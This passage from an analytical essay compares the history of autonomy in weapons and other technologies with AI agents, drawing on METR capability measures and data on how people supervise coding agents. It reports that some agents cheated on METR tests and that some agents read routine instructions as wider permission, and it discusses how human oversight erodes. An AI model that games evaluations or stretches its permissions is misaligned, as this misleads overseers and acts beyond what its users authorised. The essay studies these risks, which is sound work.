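The 30-day figure is an instruction that the Pentagon may not meet. Its physical weapons still arrive slowly. Even its rapid route for new programmes allows five years, and GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. In a June 2026 report, GAO complained that the Pentagon structures programmes to "fail slow", while technology elsewhere accelerates.

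The speed gap that Cummings described between companies and armed forces is therefore opening up inside the armed forces, between software and machines. Military software is becoming more like civilian AI agents, which makes it less useful as a precedent. If the Pentagon runs the same models as everyone else, its experience is part of the history of AI agents rather than an independent earlier case.

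### Autopilots, driverless cars and automated trading

Aircraft autopilots are at least as old as homing weapons. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an automatic stabiliser near Paris in 1914, and by the 1960s some airliners could land themselves. Engineers added functions over decades, and regulators examined most of them before passengers flew with them. This history suggests that autonomy grows gradually and that specialists notice its growth.

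But pilots did not always notice. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down, but did not mention it in the pilots' manuals. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of an aircraft they had rarely flown by hand at that height. All 228 people on board died.

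Driverless cars have followed a different course from weapons. Engineers classify them on a scale of six levels, from a car in which the driver does everything to one that can drive itself anywhere, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes adapting the scale to AI agents. The steps between levels are uneven, with a large difference between a car that a driver must supervise and one with an empty driver's seat. When Google tested a car that drove itself on motorways under supervision, some testers napped or played with their phones. The company gave up on the supervised version and worked on a car that needed no supervision.

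This is a problem for Christiano's argument that somebody will sell a slightly worse version first. If a half-automated machine makes its supervisor inattentive, it may be more dangerous than a machine with less automation or one with more, and a cautious company may skip it. Other carmakers did sell supervised versions, so the industry still produced the intermediate steps. Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded city by city. Permission to operate without a driver therefore came suddenly in one place, while use spread slowly. The public paid close attention throughout, because people could see the empty seats and newspapers reported the crashes. The spread was also slower than Cummings expected in 2017.

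Automated trading may be closer to AI agents than either, because a firm can put a program to work without building a machine. Computers took over much of American share trading during the 2000s with little public attention. On 6 May 2010, share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within an hour, and many people learned how much trading was automated. This case suggests that the use of AI agents could grow quickly and that the public could learn of it through an accident.

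### How the weights decide the forecast

A forecaster could average several reference classes instead of choosing one. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a large jump in the autonomy of AI agents over some period is 5 per cent judging by weapons, 20 per cent judging by driverless cars and 50 per cent judging by automated trading. One forecaster thinks that handing over dangerous decisions matters most, and gives the classes weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The combined chance is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 per cent. A colleague thinks that the speed of software matters most, and uses weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The same estimates then give 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 32 per cent.

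The two forecasters agree about every reference class, yet their forecasts differ by more than a factor of two. They disagree about what causes jumps, which is the kind of question the outside view was supposed to avoid. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes an instruction for a language model to think of several reference classes and weight them by how informative they are, without specifying what makes a class informative. Kokotajlo objects to people who combine forecasting methods using intuitive weights and present the result as what the research on forecasting recommends.

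Averaging at least shows whether the disagreement matters. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of a jump exceeds 10 per cent, both forecasters should support it. But if the threshold is 20 per cent, they have to argue about causes.

### What a single case can still reveal

Defenders of the comparison can stop using the weapons record as a base rate and argue instead that it reveals a causal mechanism that might also operate elsewhere. Similar arguments appear in the debate over nuclear weapons as a model for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that many used the analogy in ways that did not require the two technologies to be closely similar. In one of these works, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. He concludes that AI developers should not leave safety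 research until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time. This argument requires only that AI companies' secrets also leak, even if AI is otherwise unlike a bomb.

Hatz also repeats two warnings from this literature, that a single case is a very small sample and that history does not show what would have happened otherwise. The first matters less when the claim is about a mechanism, because one case can contain many observations. Hawley's history of the Patriot system documents the Army's confidence after 1991, its cuts to training, and the crews' trust in a wrong classification in 2003. There is separate evidence for each of these steps, and researchers can look for the same steps among people who supervise AI agents.

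Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace human oversight of AI agents back to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. They apply an idea that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. They cite reports that people who must approve a long series of requests from an agent stop paying close attention to them. Experienced programmers sometimes assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Some of this evidence comes from users' own accounts, but it is consistent with the Patriot history.

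Control over AI agents could also loosen gradually, as it has over weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long sequences of them, and recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This is sensible, and better than granting autonomy by default. But an agent's good record may be partly due to supervisors who caught its mistakes early. If their attention and skill decline as they approve fewer actions, the agent's record will make the next relaxation look safer than it is. Developers would need to test the supervisors along with the agent, for example by planting errors and counting how many the supervisors catch.

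The reply therefore refutes the claim that weapons are irrelevant to AI agents, but it does not restore the forecast. A mechanism can operate in both settings and still have different results, because other causes may cancel its effects. For example, people can undo many of an AI agent's mistakes but not a mistaken strike. Evidence that supervisors lose skill is also no guide to how often AI capability will jump. Direct studies of AI agents are better evidence of how supervisors behave today than anything from air defence. The Patriot history is more useful for the long term, because it covers more than a decade of supervision and nobody has yet supervised modern AI agents for that long.

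## Whether the growth in weapons was smooth when measured

Supporters of the small-steps view and the jump view can both find what they expect in the same weapons, because they measure different things. Nobody can measure autonomy directly, so researchers have counted the tasks that weapons can do without a person, and that count has mostly grown in small steps. Measuring the area in which a weapon may search for its own targets would have shown a difference of more than a thousandfold between two otherwise similar weapons.

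### Two inventories of weapons

In the first years of the CCW talks, participants usually cited only two or three existing weapons, such as the Harpy, as examples of autonomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to know what else armed forces already had, so Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, surveyed existing weapons. According to *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), Roff listed 284 systems in service in the five largest arms-exporting countries (the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany), drawn from the main manufacturers. Roff then marked about 20 capabilities, such as navigation, homing, identifying targets and firing, as present or absent in each system.

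Roff combined the marks into three indices: self-mobility (moving without help), self-direction (identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any were capable of self-determination. The newer trend was towards better communication and target identification, and Roff expected armed forces to give future weapons "more things and vaguer tasks". A vaguer task need not require an extra capability, because a weapon might need the same functions to destroy any radar in a valley as to destroy one particular radar.

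Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* reports, in its account of Roff's study, that homing came before every other targeting technology. It also quotes the news site Defense One, which dated the first homing missiles to the 1960s. Readers now mostly learn of Roff's dataset through press accounts like this one, because it is no longer at its original address. The 1960s date is wrong, since the Mk-24 torpedo was already homing on submarines in 1943. Homing still comes first with the corrected date, but the growth in autonomy looks slower. The gap between homing and Phalanx, which could run a whole engagement by 1980, becomes 37 years instead of at most 20.

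Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset of 381 systems followed in 2017. Boulanin and Verbruggen drew it from 12 countries, and 175 of the systems were armed. Movement was the most common use of autonomy, since 277 of the 336 systems that could move had some ability to direct themselves. They found autonomy in targeting in 154 systems:

- In 50, the software advised a person, who decided whether to attack.
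- Another 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement, most of them to protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles.
- For 31 more, mainly air-defence systems, Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish whether the software could also attack.
- The other 24, nearly all unarmed, found targets for other weapons or for commanders.

The number of weapons that could attack on their own was therefore between 49 and 80, a wide range for the most important figure in the dataset.

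Boulanin and Verbruggen report that engineers invented automatic target recognition in the 1970s and that it still worked on the same principle in 2017. The software compares what a sensor picks up with a library of stored signatures. It typically identifies a tank by its shape and height, a missile by its speed or radio emissions, and a submarine by its sound. It made many more false detections in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Sentry guns were the only weapons that used it on people, and they could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

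By this measure, very little happened for 40 years, and then the method changed quickly. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen described the use of machine learning in weapons as experimental. By 2025, both Russia and Ukraine had drones that used it to recognise targets at the front.

### What a count of functions leaves out

Both inventories depend on public information, much of it from companies that want to sell weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen looked for at least three independent sources on each system and graded how reliable the information was. They still concluded that most systems reported to navigate autonomously just follow coordinates a person has entered. Public sources can also make autonomy look rarer than it is. They found only 42 systems that could monitor or maintain themselves in some way, and suspected that brochures and news articles often omit such functions.

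The published features of loitering munitions, like those of the 28 air-defence systems that Bode and Watts catalogued, show what the weapons can do but not how they are used. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examined 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. Manufacturers advertise most of them as needing a person's approval for each strike. The Harpy is the usual example of an autonomous weapon, but it is unclear whether anyone has fielded even this one in its autonomous mode. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

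Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues cited the same two figures, 24 models and 16 countries, as evidence of a jump since 2015. But Bode and Watts describe their 24 models as a selection, so the count cannot show how fast these weapons have multiplied.

The inventories also leave out important weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen excluded guided munitions, such as torpedoes and cruise missiles, because surveying them in detail would have required a separate study. Their counts therefore miss the kind of weapon that autonomy began with. Roff included only weapons in service, which excludes LOCAAS and the Tomahawk anti-ship missile.

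Arranging today's weapons by date would make the rise in autonomy look smoother than it was, because the failures and reversals would be missing. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Boulanin and Verbruggen did include 11 cancelled systems, about 3 per cent of the total. The true share is probably higher, since companies rarely publicise failed projects.

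Weapons that stay in service also change. If a researcher dated every feature of today's Phalanx to 1980, later additions would look decades older than they are, and growth since 1980 would look slower than it was.

Even with perfect data, a count of functions would tend to rise in equal steps, however important each new function is. Suppose a weapon has 12 of Roff's capabilities and an upgrade adds one more. Its score rises from 12 to 13 whether the new capability is returning to base or firing without approval. Averaging across a country's weapons smooths the change further. If a tenth of them gain the ability to fire without approval, the average score rises by only 0.1. This change may be far more important than any before it, but on a chart it would look like any other small improvement.

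Steady growth in a count of functions is therefore weak evidence for the view that autonomy grew in small steps. To test that view properly, researchers would need a measure that can change by more than one unit at a time.

### Jumps in speed, range and explosive power

Other technologies have longer numerical records. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the research project AI Impacts examined 37 trends, including the height of structures, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the price of books. The researchers extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and looked for jumps ahead of it. Ten events clearly added more than a century of progress at once, and five added between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 seemed to add at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear for the researchers to be confident.

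These totals are too high to be typical of technology, because the researchers searched for jumps. According to Discover magazine, AI Impacts offered the public between $50 and $500 for examples of discontinuous progress. Grace therefore treats 32 per cent, the share of trends with at least one large, clear jump, as an upper limit at best.

On average, a trend had one large jump per thousand years. As a base rate, this would give a trend about a 1 per cent chance of a large jump in the next decade. The way the trends were selected makes that figure too high, but some trends include thousands of years in which little happened, which makes it too low for modern technology.

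Four of the ten large jumps involved military technology, although none of the trends measured autonomy. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in 1918, could fire a projectile about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile. To achieve this, its designers accepted small shells, a barrel that wore out quickly, and only enough accuracy to hit a city. A measure can therefore jump because designers sacrifice other qualities to improve it.

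Gradual progress in aircraft produced a jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not affect the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, a converted bomber in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner.

Intercontinental missiles had a similar effect in the late 1950s. An unpowered missile must travel extremely fast to reach another continent, so the first ones cut the time for an attack between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks anyone following progress in rockets could have predicted this.

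Autonomy in weapons could grow in the same way. Target recognition might get slightly better every year until commanders trusted it enough to remove the human check from thousands of weapons with one order.

Nuclear weapons, the most famous of the ten, added about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per kilogram, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. The best was 4,500 times as effective by 1945 and 5 million times by 1960.

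The first nuclear weapons brought thousands of years' worth of progress in explosive power by weight, but no clear jump, and possibly no advance, in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost around $10,000. Including the cost of the whole Manhattan Project raises the average for the early bombs to about $111,000 per ton. AI Impacts warns that the cost evidence is weak, partly because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

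The record of explosives is not evidence that a single AI system would suddenly take off, because it shows a jump from one generation of weapons to the next. Yudkowsky and others have used nuclear weapons as an analogy for sudden progress in AI, but Grace points out that the analogy is about how quickly a single nuclear pile (an early reactor) goes from almost inert to extremely reactive. Neither of the two AI trends in the 2020 study, chess and image labelling, had a clear jump of even ten years.

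Grace also found more jumps per trend in the features of particular products (an average of 4.6) than in other measures (0.7), counting doubtful jumps in both. The area a weapon can search is a product feature, so it is a likely place to find jumps.

### The same two weapons by function and by area

Work gives enough detail to compare two American weapons, the CBU-105 bomb and LOCAAS, in both ways. They are one step apart in a count of functions, because a person chooses the group of vehicles for the bomb to attack, whereas LOCAAS would have found its own targets.

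A LOCAAS kill box covers about 2,300 times the area that a CBU-105 does. The kill box is 62 square miles, or about 1.73 billion square feet, while the CBU-105 covers 1,500 by 500 feet, or 750,000 square feet. Work also writes that the CBU-105 can cover 15 acres if it releases its projectiles from higher up. This is odd, because 15 acres is slightly less than 750,000 square feet, but if the figure is right, the ratio is about 2,600.

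The difference matters for civilians. Suppose there is an average of one civilian lorry per square mile that the software would mistake for a missile launcher. The LOCAAS search area would contain about 62 of them, while an area the size of the CBU-105's would have roughly a one in 37 chance of containing any. The chance of a lorry being there during an attack could be lower still, because a commander can look at a small area before attacking it.

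Search area is also an incomplete measure. One CBU-105 releases 40 projectiles that each select a vehicle, while a LOCAAS had a single warhead. The CBU-105 would rank higher on the number of attacks that follow from one human decision.

The Tomahawk anti-ship missile complicates the comparison further because it had the largest search area of the three weapons but came first. It might have had to search about 700 square nautical miles for a moving ship, roughly 15 times the LOCAAS area, and the Navy fielded it years before the LOCAAS programme began. Engineers had made a very large jump in capability, but the American military never used either this missile or LOCAAS in combat.

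Converting the 2,300-fold difference into years of progress would be misleading, because the calculation requires an earlier trend and three weapons with different purposes do not establish one. By AI Impacts' standards, this would be one of the many apparent jumps with too little data behind them. The difference does show that two weapons can be close on one measure of autonomy and very far apart on another.

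### Which measures matter for harm

Work and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots are on opposite sides of the debate but emphasise many of the same measures. Work says the United States has deliberately restricted its autonomous weapons to certain classes of target and limited the area and time in which they can search. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) describes earlier weapons that detected their own targets as largely defensive, often fixed in place and close to their operators. It warns that newer ones can cover larger areas for longer and may attack more complex or changeable kinds of target. Bode and Watts want states to control the area and duration of such attacks, and to keep loitering munitions that work as autonomous weapons out of populated areas.

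Area and time matter because they affect how much can change after a person's last decision. For example, a bus can drive into the area an hour after a commander has checked it. The type of target matters too, since a mistake by a mine that attacks only submarines is less likely to kill civilians than a mistake by a drone that attacks people or vehicles.

A machine can also take over a function without making any of this worse. According to Work, modern guided weapons miss by an average of tens of feet or less. Armed forces can therefore use far fewer weapons and smaller warheads than in the Second World War, when the United States sent up to 1,000 bombers against one target.

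A count of autonomous functions would record autonomous navigation on Ukraine's drones as one more step, although its effect on the battlefield is a jump. CSIS reports that it raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. CSIS cautions that precision is not very high and that the forces may count a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success. The software also makes strikes cheaper and lets less skilled operators carry them out, so an army may launch more of them.

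The small-steps view is therefore at least broadly right about the number of functions that weapons have taken over. The jump view better fits the changes in search area, the method of recognising targets and the success rate of drones. What weapons are permitted to do can also change suddenly, as it did when Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in 1991. The most useful measures for assessing harm to civilians are what a weapon may attack, where, and for how long. These can change a great deal while the number of functions stays the same.

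No inventory of hardware can fully record these limits. Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that people set the search area, loitering time and target type before they launch a loitering weapon. An army could greatly increase the danger to civilians by marking a larger search area on a map, without buying or modifying any weapons.

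## Whether AI agents are gaining autonomy in the same way

Researchers can measure AI agents more directly than weapons. They can give successive models the same tasks and see how many each completes, and companies that run agents can count how often people approve or stop an agent's actions. On work that a computer can check, capability has grown very fast but fairly steadily. There is less evidence about what people allow agents to do and how they use them, but it suggests that people supervise agents less closely as they gain experience with them. The progress that looks most like a jump is in mathematics, where AI settled several famous problems in the autumn of 2026.

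### Time horizons as a measure of capability

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the usual measure of agents' capability. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and times skilled people on most of them. It uses the average time of those who succeed as the measure of a task's difficulty. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half.

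The curve has roughly the form *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of four hours and a *b* of 1 would complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would therefore be one hour.

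An agent with a four-hour horizon usually works alone for less than four hours. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. The 50 per cent success rate is also an average over very different kinds of tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

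In the original data, from 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and found faster doubling, every 131 days since 2023 or every 89 days since 2024. The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original rate.

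The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. The January set had 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the others. By May it was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Choices in the analysis also mattered more as models came to complete nearly all the tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, but that a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

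Some agents also cheat on the tests. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

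Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

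Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between tests and work using data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. The task lengths that models should complete 80 per cent of the time, extrapolated from their benchmark scores, are 33 times those in the OpenAI data and 41 times those in the Google data. Some of this gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, as Naam's critics have objected. If 15 per cent of real requests are impossible, a model has to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. That could explain part of a thirtyfold difference but probably not most of it. METR's trend is therefore good evidence about checkable tasks but much weaker evidence about how soon an agent could take over somebody's job.

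### Whether any model broke the trend

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, is a good candidate for a jump. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. A doubling every 131 days would have put Opus 4.6 at about seven and a half hours, so it was roughly three months ahead of that trend, and about six months ahead of the original seven-month doubling. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 might have been barely better than its predecessor or more than a year ahead of the trend.

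In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. Cotra had extended the past trend and raised the result to allow for some acceleration, but by March the forecast already seemed too low. By November, models had reportedly reached a working week, or about 40 hours.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jumps. The later figures continue this faster growth, and no single model clearly stands apart from the trend.

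Jumps can also be an artefact of the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, would require a much larger improvement.

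In its study of other technologies, AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. No AI model could realistically make a jump that large, because with a seven-month doubling, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon more than 100,000 times. A jump of three months' progress would be trivial for the speed of ships, but for AI agents three months can be most of the interval between one model and the next, which is the time a company has to learn to supervise the model it already uses.

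### What people allow agents to do

People do not have to give an agent more freedom when its time horizon grows. The most detailed public evidence on what people permit agents to do and how they use them comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and others came from customers who had built agents on its models.

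Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval, which moves the user from in the loop to on the loop. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent. Anthropic attributes the increase to steadily growing trust.

Part of the increase may come from differences between users. These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, and people who disliked it had probably stopped using it. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to tell how much individual users changed.

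The rise is also smooth only across the whole group. Automatic approval is either on or off for one person on one project, but many thousands of people change the setting on different days.

Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users still pay attention, and now monitor Claude's work instead of approving it in advance. This is plausible, but not every interruption is supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing information or corrections. Another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in some cases the person had enough help to continue alone.

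The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. It did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic concludes that its models could already work more independently than people let them. Since the 1980s, Aegis crews have similarly given their system less independence than it can handle.

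Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It may therefore have been reasonable for staff to supervise Claude less as it improved.

People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the actions that the customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on the most complex ones. The true shares are probably lower, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of all actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test the result before relying on it, so the figures may not apply to law or medicine.

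Anthropic sells these agents and argues in the same study against rules that would require a person to approve every action. It therefore has an interest in presenting the change as safe, although it also published the limitations of its data. Little comparable evidence comes from anyone else. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, which found that the agents companies deployed tended to be simple and supervised by people. It also cites Sarkar's finding that experienced software developers are more likely to accept code written by an agent. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 and reports that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week.

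In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its researchers often ran several agent sessions at once, though people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Someone supervising four agents can give each, on average, at most a quarter of their attention. Approval rates would not reveal this drop in attention, because the person might approve as many actions as before but read each request less carefully.

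### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI and Anthropic also each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers need to solve a certain logic problem. Many other results had relied on that assumption.

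On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

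AI had done nothing comparable in mathematics by the end of 2025. The size of the jump cannot be stated in years, because AI had no earlier rate of solving famous problems to compare it with. There were some intermediate steps, though. In May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, as The Decoder reported, and by July another AI model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

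Steady improvement could have produced this burst. Mathematicians have built up a stock of problems that are slightly too hard for them. A model that improves at a constant rate would solve almost none of these until it was about as good as the best mathematicians, and could then solve many within months. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped for a similar reason when aircraft became able to fly far enough.

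Some evidence supports this explanation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that the model made progress on about 9 per cent. If an earlier model could have made progress on 1 per cent, it would have had results on about 40 problems if somebody had tried it on the whole list. Until the companies publish older models' results on the same problems, outsiders cannot tell how much of the burst came from a better model and how much from trying so many problems.

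The results differ in how much the AI did alone. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude got ahead of him near the end, whereas Anthropic reported that a model found the core of its algorithm against the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input. A company takes little risk by letting a model work alone on a proof, because a computer can reject the proof if any step is wrong. The designers of LOCAAS had no such way to check a target, and METR's staff had to read the tests that models had designed to discover that the tests were useless. Mathematics could therefore advance suddenly without causing an equally sudden change in how people supervise agents elsewhere.

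### What companies have not released

The model behind the 722 manuscripts was not available to the public, and Anthropic also used an internal model against the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A gap between internal and public models can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose the time horizon of a company's best model doubles every four months, but the company releases a new model only once a year. Its staff would see three doublings over the year, while its customers would see a single eightfold increase on the day of the release.

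In 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that since October 2025 the company had been improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. On an index that combines many tests, the growth rate had risen 1.9-fold (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

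At twice the earlier rate, AI models make about two years of progress in one. An outsider who compared Anthropic's models only at the start and end of that year would find them a year ahead of the old trend and might call it a jump, while someone who saw every internal version could have watched the lead grow month by month.

Even with internal versions included, the chart has so few models that a smooth curve and a jump followed by a steeper line can look almost the same. The forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and suspected a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new top family of models, followed by a moderate acceleration as Anthropic's staff began to use them. METR's assessment counts against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump combined with a 1.63-fold steeper trend fitted the data quite well.

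Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. The public has seen even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. That reason is legitimate, but outsiders still have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

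In the public version of an earlier report, from August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and the company wrote that it might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the estimate, but a reader could easily have concluded that the company was still far from doubling its pace.

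### Agents and air-defence crews

People who supervise AI agents have moved in the same direction as air-defence crews, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Both groups tend to give up individual approval where the work is hardest to follow, as Patriot crews did when missiles came in too fast and agents' users do when a task has too many steps.

An agent's users have far more time than a ship's crew, and they can undo most of what it does. Agents also sometimes hand control back on their own. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. By contrast, Patriot did not ask its crew to check its classification of the British jet in 2003.

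Permission is less clear-cut for agents than for weapons. A Patriot crew's mode switch has a fixed meaning, but people give agents much of their authority in ordinary sentences that the agents have to interpret. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had sometimes read routine instructions as wider permission. An agent's effective permission can therefore grow without anybody changing a setting or giving a new order, and a company that tracked only its settings would miss the change.

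The most important difference for now may be practice. Patriot crews fired so rarely in 2003 that they had few chances to learn from real mistakes. Someone who gives a coding agent 50 instructions a day and interrupts 9 per cent of the time steps in four or five times a day. About a third of those interruptions involve a correction or missing information, which is enough to keep the person familiar with how the agent goes wrong. If better models made interventions of this kind ten times rarer, the same person would make one about once a week. They would then have less practice at noticing errors, and would probably be giving the agent longer and more important tasks.

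## What happened when weapons rules waited for future systems

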